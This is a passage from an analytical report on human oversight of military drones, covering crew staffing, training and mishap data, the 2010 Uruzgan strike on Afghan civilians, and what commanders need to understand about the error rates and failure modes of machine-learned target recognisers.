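The video also reaches senior commanders. Killeen and Jordan mention accounts that General Wesley Clark, NATO's supreme commander in Europe during the Kosovo war of 1999, personally redirected individual remotely piloted aircraft. They think this can be right for a strategically important target, but warn that senior commanders rarely have the full tactical picture. A live feed therefore makes mission command harder to maintain, because a general who can watch how subordinates carry out a task is tempted to choose the method for them.

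The evidence more firmly supports Killeen and Jordan's claim that distance does not make crews indifferent, since a crew may follow a man's daily routine, kill him and then watch the aftermath for hours. In 13 of the 14 focus groups that GAO held with pilots and sensor operators, participants said that witnessing or causing violence harmed them psychologically. Few of them seem to have regarded the work as a video game, although the groups comprised 105 people at three bases and were not a representative sample.

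### Pilots, officers and enlisted operators

The Air Force's first Predator pilots were officers from crewed aircraft who had already learned to navigate, share airspace with other traffic and handle emergencies. As demand grew, the Air Force also sent graduates of its ordinary pilot training straight to remotely piloted aircraft. In 2010 it created a separate career for officers who would fly only these aircraft. According to GAO, their share of the Air Force's remote pilots rose from 18 per cent (249 of 1,366) in December 2013 to 64 per cent (1,127 of 1,768) in December 2019.

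These dedicated pilots attend a flight course in Colorado, learn instrument flying in simulators in Texas, and then take a course on the Reaper. Their squadron adds six to seventeen weeks of training for its own missions. The Air Force designed the sequence to produce a crew member ready for combat in about a year. It had evidently concluded that Reaper pilots did not need years of experience in a cockpit, but it still wanted them to be commissioned officers who had learned to fly.

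After Congress passed the defence act for 2017, the Air Force also admitted enlisted pilots, but only to the RQ-4 Global Hawk, an unarmed reconnaissance aircraft that pilots direct largely by keyboard and mouse. The Air Force may have doubted that enlisted airmen would have enough flying skill for the Reaper, and it may also have objected to letting them decide whether to fire.

Patterson (2017), a lieutenant colonel in the Arizona Air National Guard with more than 3,000 hours of remote flying operations, assumes in *Enlisted RPA Pilots* that enlisted airmen could fly the Reaper if they received the same training as officers. He treats authority as a separate matter from skill, because an officer's commission carries the legal power to risk lives and equipment, and the accountability for doing so. He cites David Blair, a Georgetown professor and Predator and Reaper pilot, who had objected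 that enlisted pilots would do an officer's work without an officer's pay or authority. Blair also foresaw an awkward situation in which a lieutenant could make a decision but the technical sergeant at the next station would need someone else to make it.

Patterson proposes that an enlisted pilot and an enlisted sensor operator fly each Reaper while one officer commands three of these crews. All officers would qualify as mission commanders and would fly only enough to remain proficient. He says the scheme needs no new equipment but admits that the Air Force had no doctrine for such a commander. Its flight rules also made the pilot in command the final authority over the aircraft "regardless of rank", so those rules would have to change.

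Under the proposal, the officer who decides whether to fire would supervise three missions and could give each only a third of their attention. A pilot who has watched a house for six hours knows things about it that this officer does not. Patterson believes that existing operations centres would give the officer enough awareness, and he calls for war games and flight tests of the concept. If the centres do not provide enough, the officer will depend on the enlisted pilot's description when deciding whether to fire, much as the Patriot crew depended on the symbol on its display.

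The Army never required its operators to be officers or pilots. Its enlisted soldiers have flown the small RQ-7 Shadow and the MQ-1C Gray Eagle, a close relative of the Predator. Operators direct both aircraft by entering routes, headings and heights instead of moving a stick. Both can also land automatically, and landing is one of the hardest skills for a remote pilot to learn.

An Army review in March 2015 found that most pilots in certain units had not completed fundamental training tasks during the previous fiscal year, according to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2015). Units did not have to include this training in their reports to higher command, so the Army did not know how widespread the problem was. GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2017) found that neither the Army nor the Air Force had fully applied four of five key principles for planning its pilot workforce. The Air Force did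 not have enough pilots. The Army's pilots had not had enough training, so the lower entry requirement had not by itself produced competent crews.

### What the accident records can separate

Accident records might show whether trained pilots made the Air Force's aircraft safer. Remotely piloted aircraft have generally crashed more often than crewed ones, and several researchers have looked for the human causes.

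Taranto's *A Human Factors Analysis of USAF Remotely Piloted Aircraft Mishaps* (2013) covers 88 Predator and Reaper mishaps from 2006 to 2011, all of which involved human error. The two aircraft handle differently, but crews fly both from the same type of control station. Investigators had already coded each mishap using a standard Pentagon scheme, which distinguishes the unsafe act, the conditions that preceded it, poor supervision and wider organisational influences. An aerospace medicine specialist and a physiologist recoded a sample, and their agreement with the investigators was moderate to good.

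Taranto then tested whether the codes could be used to predict if a Predator or a Reaper had been involved, as they should if the aircraft's design strongly shaped crews' mistakes. The broad categories showed no difference between the two aircraft, and of twenty narrower ones, his statistical model retained only organisational climate. He concluded that the patterns of error did not differ significantly, and that standards for human performance should be based on the control station rather than the aircraft.

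That conclusion goes somewhat beyond Taranto's evidence. The control station was the same throughout, so the study could not show what a better one would have changed, and with only 88 cases he could have missed a modest difference between the aircraft. The data also do not cover crew training. He checked the phase of flight, the severity of the mishap and whether it arose in operations or maintenance, but not whether the pilot had come from a crewed aircraft. He could hardly have tested the new career field, because it began only in 2010.

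His figures for mishaps in general suggest a different conclusion. By then, the Predator had averaged 7.58 mishaps per 100,000 flight hours over its service life, and the Reaper 4.58. The Air Force trained both groups of crews and gave them the same station, so the aircraft itself probably explains part of the gap. Experience may also explain some of it, since the Air Force had made many of its early mistakes on the Predator before the Reaper arrived.

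An earlier study, *Recurrent error pathways in HFACS data* (Tvaryanas and Thompson, 2008), used the same kind of coding to look for recurring chains of error in 95 Predator mishaps and safety incidents from fiscal years 1997 to 2005. It has a similar limit, in that a study of a single aircraft can find weak points in how a service runs it but cannot compare aircraft designs. It also cannot compare the two kinds of officer pilot, because the crews of those years all predate the separate career.

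The Army's records are also hard to interpret. Human error accounted for 40 per cent of Shadow mishaps in fiscal years 2019 to 2021, up from 17 per cent in the previous three years, according to the U.S. Army's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Safety*. This share can rise even if the number of human errors does not. For example, if people cause 17 of 100 mishaps and better engines reduce the other 83 to about 25, the human share rises to 40 per cent. A fall in other mishaps probably does not fully explain the increase, because the rate of Shadow mishaps in the Army's middle categories of severity nearly doubled while flight hours fell. Operators who flew less may have lost proficiency.

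Comparing these shares with the 80 to 90 per cent that Taranto gives for aviation in general does not show whether enlisted soldiers with automatic landing make fewer mistakes than officers. A drone whose engine often fails will have a low share of human error however badly its operators fly. The Army and the Air Force also use different aircraft for different missions, which makes the effect of their different crews hard to isolate. A better test would compare mishaps per flight hour for pilots with and without experience in crewed aircraft, flying the same Reapers on similar missions. The Air Force has had both groups since 2010, so it probably has the data.

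### Too few crews

The qualification rules mattered more because the Air Force could not find enough people who met them. It measures demand in *combat lines*, each of which keeps an aircraft present over a region almost around the clock. It flew 33 lines in 2008 and 60 in 2015. In August 2015 it had 908 active-duty pilots for its Predators and Reapers, or about 15 per line, although Air National Guard crews flew too and not every pilot was available for missions. GAO gives these staffing figures for active-duty crews and for the main Reaper school, at Holloman Air Force Base in New Mexico:

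| Group | Date | Funded posts | People assigned | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilots | August 2015 | 1,168 | 908 | 22% |
| Pilots | September 2019 | 1,652 | 1,320 | 20% |
| Sensor operators | September 2019 | 1,277 | 919 | 28% |
| Pilot instructors at Holloman | September 2019 | 147 | 110 | 25% |
| Sensor operator instructors at Holloman | September 2019 | 141 | 82 | 42% |

The number of pilots grew by 45 per cent in four years, but the number of pilot posts grew almost as fast. The official count of instructor posts understated the instructor shortage, because the Air Force had calculated it in 2009 for a course of 49 training days, and by 2019 the course lasted 83. Contractors taught 53 per cent of the course, active-duty instructors taught 27 per cent, and 20 per cent was not taught. Of 25 new instructors who arrived for one training session, 17 had never been an instructor or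 evaluator in a squadron. With crews in short supply, the Air Force suspended about 15 per cent of the syllabus in June 2019 to shorten the course, so new crews received less training.

Squadrons could not easily make up for this. They had flown combat missions without a break since 2007, and crews could do only the training that fitted into those missions. In 12 of GAO's 14 focus groups, people said they had trouble getting enough sleep. Their shifts changed every five to eight weeks, while the human performance team at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada recommended three to four months to let the body adjust. Health officials at one base said crew members often misreported how much they had rested. Some said they did not want to leave their work to others. Across the Air Force, more than half of the mishaps that investigators attribute to fatigue happen between 1 and 7 a.m., and they tend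 to be more common with remotely piloted aircraft.

The Air Force first tried to retain crews with money, offering pilots up to $35,000 a year to extend their service. In fiscal year 2019, 75 per cent of eligible remote pilots with a background in crewed aircraft accepted, but only 53 per cent of dedicated remote pilots did. Acceptance is an imperfect measure of retention, since a pilot can stay without taking the bonus. Contractors were offering experienced sensor operators more than $100,000 a year. After the Air Force introduced special payments for sensor operators, the share of first-term operators who re-enlisted rose from 42 per cent in 2017 to 64 per cent in the first part of fiscal year 2019.

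The Air Force also moved some of the workload to the Air National Guard, and it opened Reaper operations at a base in South Carolina to give crews more choice of where to live. From 2015 it drew up more than 140 initiatives, on matters from shift patterns to childcare, and later described the result as "an almost 90 percent solution". GAO found that the Air Force had marked some initiatives complete although the promised change had not happened. These included a new Reaper wing that did not yet exist.

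Some qualified aviators also held staff posts. GAO reports that in August 2018 the Air Force identified 513 of 2,783 non-operational staff posts that lacked adequate justification for requiring an aviator's expertise. Filling such a post takes a pilot away from flying or teaching.

The most important reform was a January 2017 policy that gives units separate periods for combat and training. It was in place by June 2024, according to the follow-up notes to GAO's *Unmanned Aerial Systems* (2020). Officials credited high retention and reduced requirements, so the Air Force solved the problem partly by asking less of its crews. The Air Force also recalculated the number of instructors in December 2023 and now does so every year. The notes end in January 2025 and contain no new staffing figures, so they don't show whether Reaper crews still have their training periods in 2026.

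### One pilot with several aircraft

The Air Force was short of pilots, so it had an interest in letting each one fly more than one aircraft. In the mid-2000s it began trying a station from which one pilot could control up to four Predators, each with its own sensor operator. Its 2009 plan for unmanned aircraft assumed that this *multi-aircraft control* would allow it to operate with many fewer pilots. By the early 2010s the Air Force had set aside the idea of using it widely, and pilots still normally flew one aircraft each.

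The Air Force has published little about the results, but the structure of the work suggests that the problem was several aircraft needing the same pilot at once. A Predator circling over a quiet village needs its pilot only occasionally, but it needs his full attention when its crew prepares an attack or ice forms on the wings. Suppose each of four aircraft needs the pilot's full attention for 10 per cent of the time, independently of the others. At least two will then need him at once about 5 per cent of the time, which is more than an hour a day. If each needs him for 30 per cent of the time, the overlap rises to 35 per cent. In real missions the overlap is greater, because aircraft that support the same battle tend to become busy together.

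A second pilot can take over an aircraft when this happens, but he must already be on duty, and he starts without knowing what the first has seen. The reduction in crew is also smaller than "one pilot for four aircraft" suggests. Four ordinary crews have eight members, while the new station needs one pilot and four sensor operators, or six people with a pilot in reserve. By 2019 the Air Force had a larger shortage of sensor operators than of pilots, and multi-aircraft control would not have reduced the number of sensor operators it needed.

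The timing of the trials probably also hurt. They took place when demand was growing fastest, and squadrons that could not find time for their ordinary training would have struggled to learn a new way of working.

Air Force Special Operations Command has since returned to the idea with newer software. It wants one crew to direct several Reapers as well as smaller drones that the Reapers release in flight. As far as is publicly known, it has demonstrated this but does not yet use it on routine missions. Patterson's scheme instead keeps one pilot for each aircraft and uses fewer officers.

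### When the aircraft flies itself

Newer Reapers can take off and land automatically, and Air Force crews have done both over the satellite link. The satellite delay then matters much less, because an onboard computer makes the corrections. The forward team still has to fuel, arm and inspect the aircraft, but it no longer needs a pilot who can land one by hand. Automation also weakens the case for recruiting pilots of crewed aircraft. Some of their knowledge is still useful, such as how other traffic behaves and when weather is becoming dangerous, but the Air Force already teaches this to people who have never flown a fighter.

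Automation removes the constant feedback a pilot gets from steering by hand, which may alert him early that the aircraft is responding oddly. A supervisor who enters a route learns very little as long as the aircraft follows it, so he has to learn its limits by practising failures in a simulator and talking to people who tested the software. He particularly needs to know what the aircraft will do after it loses its link. His commander therefore has to protect time for this practice, which both services found hard even when their crews were steering by hand.

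Keeping watch is about as much of a strain whether a person or software steers the aircraft. A 20-hour flight still takes two or three shifts, and each incoming crew still has to learn what the previous one saw, such as a pipe on a roof. Automation may even increase the work. Commanders asked for more Predators and Reapers because the aircraft were useful, and if software makes each flight cheaper, they will probably ask for more flights. Somebody then has to watch the additional video or trust software to watch it.

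In the future Patterson describes, Reapers fly almost entirely by themselves, each with two or three small drones, and an officer who is not a pilot commands the group. Enlisted specialists monitor the health of the aircraft, keep communications secure and obtain clearance to use the airspace. His list of their duties does not include checking whether the software has recognised a target correctly. Today, Reaper crews recognise targets by eye, with help from analysts. Once software recognises targets first, the team will also need someone responsible for technical oversight.

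## The Uruzgan strike of 2010: authority spread over several sites

On 21 February 2010 American helicopter crews attacked three vehicles in southern Afghanistan, believing they carried Taliban fighters. Everyone in the vehicles was a civilian. A Predator crew in Nevada had followed them for about three and a half hours, while analysts in Florida and officers at two headquarters in Afghanistan watched the same video. The Army captain who ordered the attack could not see the video and had to rely on what others told him.

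Major General Timothy McHale of the US Army investigated the strike. Cloud, Moore and Welsh (2011) published the official transcript of the radio and cockpit conversations in *Transcripts of U.S. drone attack*. The most detailed reconstruction is Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (3)*, in which the geographer Derek Gregory compares the transcript with McHale's interviews. Most of what follows comes from Gregory's reconstruction.

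### Who was where

The captain was the *ground force commander* of a search for a bomb workshop in the village of Khod, in Uruzgan province. He had a twelve-man Special Forces team and about fifty Afghan police and soldiers, according to Geographical Imaginations' *Under Afghan Skies (2)* (2020). An Air Force sergeant with him served as air controller, talking to the aircraft and clearing them to fire on the captain's orders. The analysts in Florida, called *screeners*, typed what they saw in the video into a chat room. McHale was surprised that a civilian contractor led them, the Los Angeles Times (2011) reported.

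| Participants | Location | Saw the video? | Main contacts | Power over the attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ground commander and air controller | Khod | No | Aircraft by radio; Kandahar by satellite | Could order it in self-defence |
| Predator crew | Nevada | Yes | Controller by radio; analysts and Kandahar by chat | Could fire their own missile if cleared |
| Video analysts | Florida | Yes | Predator crew and Kandahar by chat | None |
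| Special operations headquarters | Kandahar | Yes | Crew and analysts by chat; ground commander by satellite | Could stop it, if they knew of it |
| Higher headquarters | Bagram | Yes | Kandahar by telephone | Could give Kandahar orders |
| Helicopter crews | In the air nearby | No | Controller by radio | Could hold their fire |

The controller had no access to the chat room and the analysts had no radio link to him, so their reports normally reached him through the Predator crew.

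### From the first sighting to the attack

During the night the captain's team intercepted Taliban radio calls to gather for an attack. At 4.54 a.m. the crew of an AC-130 gunship found the vehicles five or six kilometres from his troops. The controller immediately called them "bad", although the gunship's infra-red sensors showed only warm shapes. He still wanted positive identification before anyone fired. The gunship ran short of fuel and left at 5.34, and the Predator crew carried on alone.

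The captain decided to let the vehicles come closer. He asked for helicopters as a precaution, but by the time the request reached their crews, it had become a call for help from troops already in combat. After take-off, the helicopter crews' lieutenant mentioned trucks with heavy weapons, which the Predator crew had not identified.

Shortly before 7 a.m. two F-15 jets flew over, against the captain's wishes, and the vehicles turned west, away from Khod. The controller thought they might be trying to flank his troops (attack them from the side), and the pilot replied that he could not yet tell. At 7.10 the lead analyst wrote that the vehicles seemed to be "evading the area", and then that they were too far away to be flanking anyone. The Predator's intelligence coordinator replied that the jets had spooked them. The crew never passed the analyst's assessment to the controller.

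At 8.43 the helicopters received clearance to attack. They fired missiles and rockets and stopped when a crew saw brightly coloured clothing, which suggested that women and children were present, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. report faults drone crew, command posts in Afghan civilian deaths* (2010). By then the vehicles were 11 to 15 kilometres from the captain's troops, depending on the account. That was at least about twice as far away as when the gunship found them.

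The number of dead is uncertain. U.S. Forces Afghanistan's *U.S. releases Uruzgan investigation findings* (2010) reports up to 23 killed and 12 injured. In 2011 the Los Angeles Times reported at least 15 killed. Swanson, a peace campaigner, writes that survivors counted 23 dead and the US military 15 or 16. The Army made 23 compensation payments to families of the dead, which supports the higher figure. Two of the dead were children, according to The Week's *Anatomy of a tragic error*.

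### The reports of children

At 5.36 a.m. the analysts reported at least one child near one of the vehicles, and two minutes later they reported two. The Predator crew did not believe it. The camera operator doubted that children would be out at that hour, and the pilot complained that the analysts were quicker to report children than rifles. The pilot then told the controller that the analysts were reporting "two possible children".

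The analysts had apparently not written "possible". When an intelligence NCO later read their messages aloud to McHale's team from a printout, none of those about children contained the word. But he may not have read them verbatim, and he maintained that everything had been "possible" before the attack.

At 5.40 the analysts reported that a man had helped a child into a vehicle. The crew saw what looked like a scuffle, which may have been the same movement. The pilot reported the potential use of human shields without asking the analysts, so a sighting that might have suggested a family became a reason to suspect the men.

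The pilot raised the matter again at 7.38, according to Salon's *How the U.S. kills civilians in Afghanistan* (2011). He reported 21 "military-age males", no females and two possible children, and the controller asked whether that meant teenagers or toddlers. The camera operator guessed about twelve, and the pilot answered "early teens", again before consulting the analysts, who then confirmed the estimate and later reduced the count to one adolescent. In the transcript reproduced in *Hellfire from Paradise Ranch*, the controller promised to tell the ground commander but added that a child of twelve or thirteen with a weapon was just as dangerous.

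The captain later told McHale that some of the Afghans who fought beside his team were as young as twelve, so a report of adolescents may have given him little reason to hesitate. The helicopter crews heard about at least three weapons and 21 military-age males, according to an account quoted in Dead Wild Roses' *5000 Dollars and One Goat* (2015), but nobody told them about adolescents or children.

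The pilot could have asked the analysts about age before he answered, and the controller could have asked who had seen the children and who doubted it. The analysts share responsibility for the later estimate because they agreed to it, but they could not hear how the pilot had relayed their first reports. Staff at the Kandahar headquarters were better placed to object because they could read the chat and had a link to the captain. The night watch officer there had held the post for three weeks with little training, and told McHale that he "just monitored and saw what happened". His three more senior colleagues were asleep. At 5.46 the Predator's coordinator, reading from the chat, said that Kandahar had called the small figures midgets.

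### A different decision in Kandahar

A more experienced officer took over the watch at 7.35. He saw that the vehicles were moving away, but he was unsure whether the rules allowed an attack, so he fetched the unit's military lawyer, Captain Brad Cowan. Cowan saw no hostile act or intent in the video. He reasoned that with such a poor picture, anyone the analysts could identify as a child must be fairly young, which was the opposite of what the Predator crew had concluded.

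At 8.20 Colonel Gus Benton, who commanded the higher headquarters at Bagram, called Lieutenant Colonel Brian Petit, the commander in Kandahar. Benton did not give a direct order, but Petit understood that Benton wanted an attack. Petit nevertheless listened to his lawyer and accepted another unit's offer to send helicopters that would force the vehicles to stop so that troops could search them.

The captain in Khod knew nothing of this plan. He had new reports of fighters gathering to the south and of women and children leaving nearby villages, and he believed the enemy was surrounding him. He did not need Kandahar's permission to attack vehicles in open country. He says he reported his intention between 8.20 and 8.30, but the surviving records of his reports before the strike end earlier. The watch officer told McHale that if he had known, "we would have stopped that".

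### What the investigation found

McHale concluded that the Predator crew had reported inaccurately and had ignored or played down signs that the vehicles were not an attacking force. The command posts had failed to give the captain the evidence and analysis that would have shown him this. McHale praised the captain's patience but found that he did not clearly understand who was in the vehicles or where they were going, and that he had too many tasks and too little support. The two command posts also took twelve hours to report likely civilian casualties, which they should have reported at once.

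The Air Force's own inquiry defended the pilot, arguing that he had properly reported the vehicles' position and direction and left the captain to decide whether they were flanking. This defence is not very convincing, because the pilot had freely passed on other interpretations, such as "tactical movement" and human shields, and the captain reached his conclusion without knowing that an analyst disagreed.

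General Stanley McChrystal, the American and NATO commander in Afghanistan, reprimanded four officers and admonished two. He approved harder training scenarios, case studies, standard terms for stressful situations and a mobile team to train command posts in the field. He also asked the Air Force for guidance on using remotely piloted aircraft. McHale wanted to ban the term "military-age male" because it had come to imply hostility, and McChrystal agreed. None of the measures that U.S. Forces Afghanistan announced gave the analysts direct contact with a ground commander.

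The special operations headquarters in Kandahar was 600 metres from the conventional regional headquarters but belonged to a different chain of command. The regional headquarters had no part in planning the search. In mid-March McChrystal brought most special operations troops under his direct control, although Stars and Stripes' *Report faults drone crews in attack that killed Afghan civilians* says it was unclear whether the strike was the reason.

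McHale found that the decision to attack complied with the rules of engagement but violated the intent of McChrystal's directive on limiting civilian casualties. Holder (2022), in *Compliance Trap*, uses the strike to challenge the assumption that better compliance with the law of war is the key to protecting civilians. The captain could satisfy the rules by sincerely believing that a threat was imminent, and he based that belief on reports he could not check.

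### Too many watchers or too little access

The strike is only partly explained by the idea that so many people were watching that nobody took responsibility for the judgement. That idea fits the night watch in Kandahar, and a conversation in which the Predator crew wondered how children would affect the legality of an attack and the pilot remarked that this was not so much their concern. But everyone knew that the decision to attack was the captain's, and the additional watchers included the people who judged the situation best. If only the captain, the controller and the Predator crew had been involved, nobody would have reported small children or doubted the flanking manoeuvre.

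Nobody was responsible for the assessment on which the decision depended. The captain knew about the intercepted radio calls, the analysts had examined the video most closely, and staff at Kandahar had measured the distance, but no one had the job of combining this information and telling the captain where it conflicted.

The other explanation is that the one person with authority had no direct access to the evidence. This accounts for more of what happened, but a video screen in Khod would probably not have been enough. Benton had authority and the video, and he still believed that the vehicles were approaching Khod, although a symbol on the screen showed their direction. The Predator crew had watched for longer and also misjudged them. The captain could hardly have studied the video for hours while running a search in which his troops detained seventy men, so he needed a reliable assessment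 more than the video itself.

The analyst's message about flanking might have mattered more to him than the reports of children, because it contradicted his main reason for attacking. Whether it would have changed his mind is uncertain. He had other signs of an attack, and the controller already wanted to destroy the vehicles before the Predator crew had clearly described anyone in them.

### Stopping an attack and reporting doubt

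The headquarters in Kandahar had the power to stop the attack but could not use it without being told of the attack. There was time to ask for its approval, although a commander under fire cannot wait for a headquarters to approve every shot. Kandahar staff measured a straight-line distance of 12.8 kilometres from the vehicles to Khod. Earlier in the night the vehicles had rarely exceeded 16 kilometres an hour, and at that speed they would have needed at least 48 minutes to get there. The captain expected them within 15 to 20 minutes, for which they would have had to average 38 to 51 kilometres an hour on mountain tracks. They had sped up by then, but one helicopter pilot thought they would need about three hours.

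A workable rule would let the ground commander fire at once on an attacker who is close, and require him to notify headquarters when the suspected enemy is far away or retreating. Headquarters would then need a quick way to answer. In Uruzgan the captain's satellite radio was probably switched off to save its batteries, so to reach him an officer in Kandahar had to type a message to the pilot in Nevada. The pilot would then radio the controller to ask that the captain turn on his satellite phone.

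The crew, the analysts and the controller should also be able to demand a pause if they see evidence that contradicts the reason for an attack. Such pauses would sometimes let real fighters escape or come closer, so the commander would need the power to override a pause when his troops are in immediate danger.

The pilot told McHale that when the crew was unsure of an analyst's report, he would call it "possible". The controller could not tell from that word whether the analysts were unsure or the crew disagreed with them. If the pilot had said "The analysts report two children, but we have not seen them", the controller would have known there was a dispute to settle. Crews should also separate what they saw from what they inferred. "The vehicles have turned west" is an observation, while "flanking" attributes a hostile purpose to the driver.

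An analyst can be certain of one part of a report and unsure of another. In April 2011 an analyst in Indiana was watching a firefight between Marines and Taliban, shortly before a Predator strike killed American troops. The Portland Press Herald reports that he first identified three people as friendly, then withdrew this and wrote that he could not tell who they were, but remained certain that they were shooting away from the Marines. The Predator's intelligence coordinator doubted that they were shooting in that direction. A commander who heard every message as the analyst typed it might have been confused by the corrections. One report that gave the direction of fire as certain and the identities as unknown would have served him better.

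These cases support a direct line from the analysts to the person who decides, but only one named analyst should use it. She should be able to speak to the controller and hear him repeat the report, so that she can correct any word he changes. Because the controller already had several aircraft to deal with, she should use the line only when her assessment contradicts the reason for an attack. Her assessment should reach the commander as advice, with her reasons, because she would sometimes be wrong. The lead analyst in Florida also found it suspicious that the travellers stopped to pray at dawn, because she had learned in training that fighters do this before an attack.

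A technical specialist needs the same access when software recognises the targets. If she warns that snow makes the recogniser unreliable and an operator shortens this to "possible error", the commander cannot judge how serious the problem is.

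## A machine-learned target recogniser: what its supervisor has to know

When a technical officer warns that snow has made a recogniser unreliable, the commander has to decide whether to ground the aircraft or just have their alerts checked more carefully. To make that decision, she needs to understand roughly how the recogniser learned to recognise military vehicles, what its score means, and why a good test result can mislead her.

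### From labelled images to a score

Developers start with many thousands of aerial images in which people have drawn a box around each vehicle and labelled it, here as "military" or "civilian". The recogniser is a *neural network*, a program that uses millions of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn the pixels in a box into a score. At first the weights are random and the scores meaningless. The training software compares each score with the label, calculates a penalty for the error, and changes every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the penalty. A common penalty is the negative logarithm of the score for the correct label. If a military vehicle scores 0.9 for "military", the penalty is about 0.1, and if it scores 0.1, the penalty is 2.3. Confident mistakes therefore change the weights most.

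The network may use anything in the images that lowers the penalty, since nobody tells it to look for gun barrels or caterpillar tracks. If most of the military vehicles stood on the dirt of a training ground and most of the civilian ones on asphalt, the network can do well by recognising dirt. It also learns the labellers' mistakes. Developers keep some labelled images out of the training and test the network on those to see whether it has merely memorised its examples. This test will not expose the reliance on dirt if the held-back images come from the same training ground.

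The score runs from 0 to 1, but it often isn't a true probability. It is *calibrated* if, for example, about 80 per cent of the vehicles that score 0.8 are military. Developers can check and correct the calibration, but only for the kind of images they have. A network with just two labels has no way to indicate that an object is unlike anything in its training data. A snowplough may score 0.97 for "military" even if there were none in the training images, because the scores for the two labels must add up to 1.

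### Missed vehicles and false alarms

The recogniser raises an alert when a vehicle's score passes a *threshold*. A lower threshold catches more military vehicles but also flags more civilian ones, and a higher threshold does the reverse. Only a better recogniser or better images can reduce missed military vehicles and false alarms at once.

Suppose 1,000 vehicles use the road in one night and 20 of them are military. The recogniser flags 95 per cent of the military vehicles and 2 per cent of the civilian ones, so it flags 19 military vehicles and about 20 civilian ones. About half of its 39 alerts are therefore false, even though it wrongly flags only one civilian vehicle in fifty. The table shows how this changes with the threshold, the conditions and the traffic. All the figures are invented.

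| Situation | Military vehicles flagged | Civilian vehicles flagged | Alerts | Civilian share of alerts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As tested (95% and 2%) | 19 of 20 | 20 of 980 | 39 | 51% |
| Higher threshold (80% and 0.5%) | 16 of 20 | 5 of 980 | 21 | 23% |
| Snow triples false alarms (95% and 6%) | 19 of 20 | 59 of 980 | 78 | 76% |
| Camouflage hides most targets (45% and 2%) | 9 of 20 | 20 of 980 | 29 | 69% |
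| As tested, but on a military supply road | 190 of 200 | 16 of 800 | 206 | 8% |

The testers may have accurately reported a far better result. If half the vehicles in their trial were military, the same recogniser would produce about 95 correct alerts for every 2 false ones, so 98 per cent of its alerts would be correct, compared with 49 per cent on the road in the example.

Overall accuracy is an even worse guide. The recogniser classifies 97.9 per cent of the thousand vehicles correctly, but a broken one that never flagged anything would reach 98 per cent. Maven, the American military's main platform for intelligence and targeting, is roughly 60 per cent accurate, according to Pentagon data reported in Military Times' *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (2026). A commander could not work out from that number alone how many alerts to expect or how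 many of them would be wrong.

Choosing the threshold means weighing one kind of harm against another, so a commander should make the decision, even if an engineer types in the number. In the example, the higher threshold avoids false alerts on about fifteen civilian vehicles but misses three more military ones. Whether that is worth it depends on what happens after an alert. A false alarm may only waste some of an operator's time if he must approve every attack, but it may kill a driver if the aircraft fires unless the operator objects.

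### When the test results no longer apply

A *distribution shift* is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use, and it makes the tested error rates unreliable. Snow can cover the features that distinguish a tanker from a launcher. A new camera angle, a different season or a make of lorry common only in the region where the system is deployed can have similar effects. All of these can happen without anyone intending to mislead the system.

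Camouflage differs because the enemy chooses it and will keep using whatever works. Ihor Matviyuk, who directs the Ukrainian drone company Aero Center, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of targets because they are camouflaged. He was describing his experience at the front, not a controlled trial, but a recogniser tested on uncovered vehicles could easily miss that large a share of camouflaged ones. Decoys, by contrast, increase false alarms.

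A software update can also invalidate a test. Retraining the network with pictures of snow changes weights that it also uses in summer. The old and new versions may both flag 2 per cent of civilian vehicles, but the old one flags tankers and the new one cattle lorries. An operator who has learned to doubt alerts on tankers then doubts the wrong alerts. Retraining can shift the whole range of scores too, so that the old threshold gives a different balance between misses and false alarms. Even an unchanged network may perform differently after an update to the camera's image processing.

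Repeating the tests helps if the testers have enough examples. Suppose they drive 50 civilian vehicles past the aircraft in snow and the recogniser flags none of them. If its true false-alarm rate in snow were 6 per cent, it would still pass this test about one time in 22. The result makes a rate that high unlikely, but 50 vehicles are far too few to show that the rate is as low as 2 per cent.

A unit can notice some changes for itself. When false alarms triple, the number of alerts doubles from 39 to 78. A technical officer who keeps count will see this, although she still has to find out whether more military vehicles have arrived. Missed targets are much harder to notice. In the camouflage example, the number of alerts falls from 39 to 29, which might just mean a quiet night. To find the missed military vehicles, somebody has to look at the vehicles the software did not flag. Only 11 of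 those 971 are military, and a random check of 50 would have a 44 per cent chance of including at least one.

### Questions for the operator, the commander and the technical officer

A supervisor mostly needs from this material a set of questions to ask and enough understanding to recognise a bad answer. The questions differ by role because people in different roles can change different things.

| Role | Questions | What the answers can change |
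|---|---|---|
| Operator | Which harmless vehicles on this road does the recogniser flag most often? What can I check besides its score? How long do I have, and what happens if I do nothing? | Which alerts he examines longest and which he refuses |
| Commander | How many military and civilian vehicles do we expect? How many of every hundred alerts will then be civilian? How many more targets would a higher threshold miss? | The threshold, the area, the hours, and whether a person must approve each attack |
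| Technical officer | How many of the test images resembled tonight's conditions? Have the network, the threshold or the camera software changed since the test? Who checks the vehicles that the recogniser did not flag? | Her advice to fly, to restrict the mission or to test again |

No one person can answer the commander's question about civilian alerts. Intelligence staff estimate the traffic, testers supply the error rates, and the technical officer judges whether those rates still hold. Somebody must then combine the three into a rough answer, and in Uruzgan nobody had that job. If the intelligence staff can say only that between 10 and 40 of the thousand vehicles are military, the civilian share of alerts could be anywhere from a third to two thirds, even if the error rates are exactly right. That range is still narrow enough to decide whether the aircraft may fire without approval.

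The operator needs less arithmetic. If he knows that about half the alerts are civilian, he will treat an alert as a reason to look and not as an identification. Examples of the recogniser's mistakes would probably help him more than a lecture on neural networks.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a general framework for human oversight, divides the work in a similar way. It separates real-time oversight, in which a person corrects or stops single outputs, from systemic oversight, in which somebody looks at many outputs together and recalibrates or retrains the system. A further layer enforces regulations and contracts. In the paper's hospital example, a radiologist corrects one patient's report while a system designer watches for a gradual loss of performance. The operator's work corresponds roughly to real-time oversight and the technical officer's to systemic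 oversight, except that the technical officer can seldom retrain anything herself. The commander is harder to place, because she sets the task as well as overseeing it.

Gaube and colleagues also stress that a person can intervene only if she understands that something is wrong and has the means to change it. Without the means, she is made responsible for harm she cannot prevent. An operator is in much the same position if she knows all about snow but cannot raise the threshold, slow the aircraft or get more time.

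### Does knowing about AI reduce misplaced trust?

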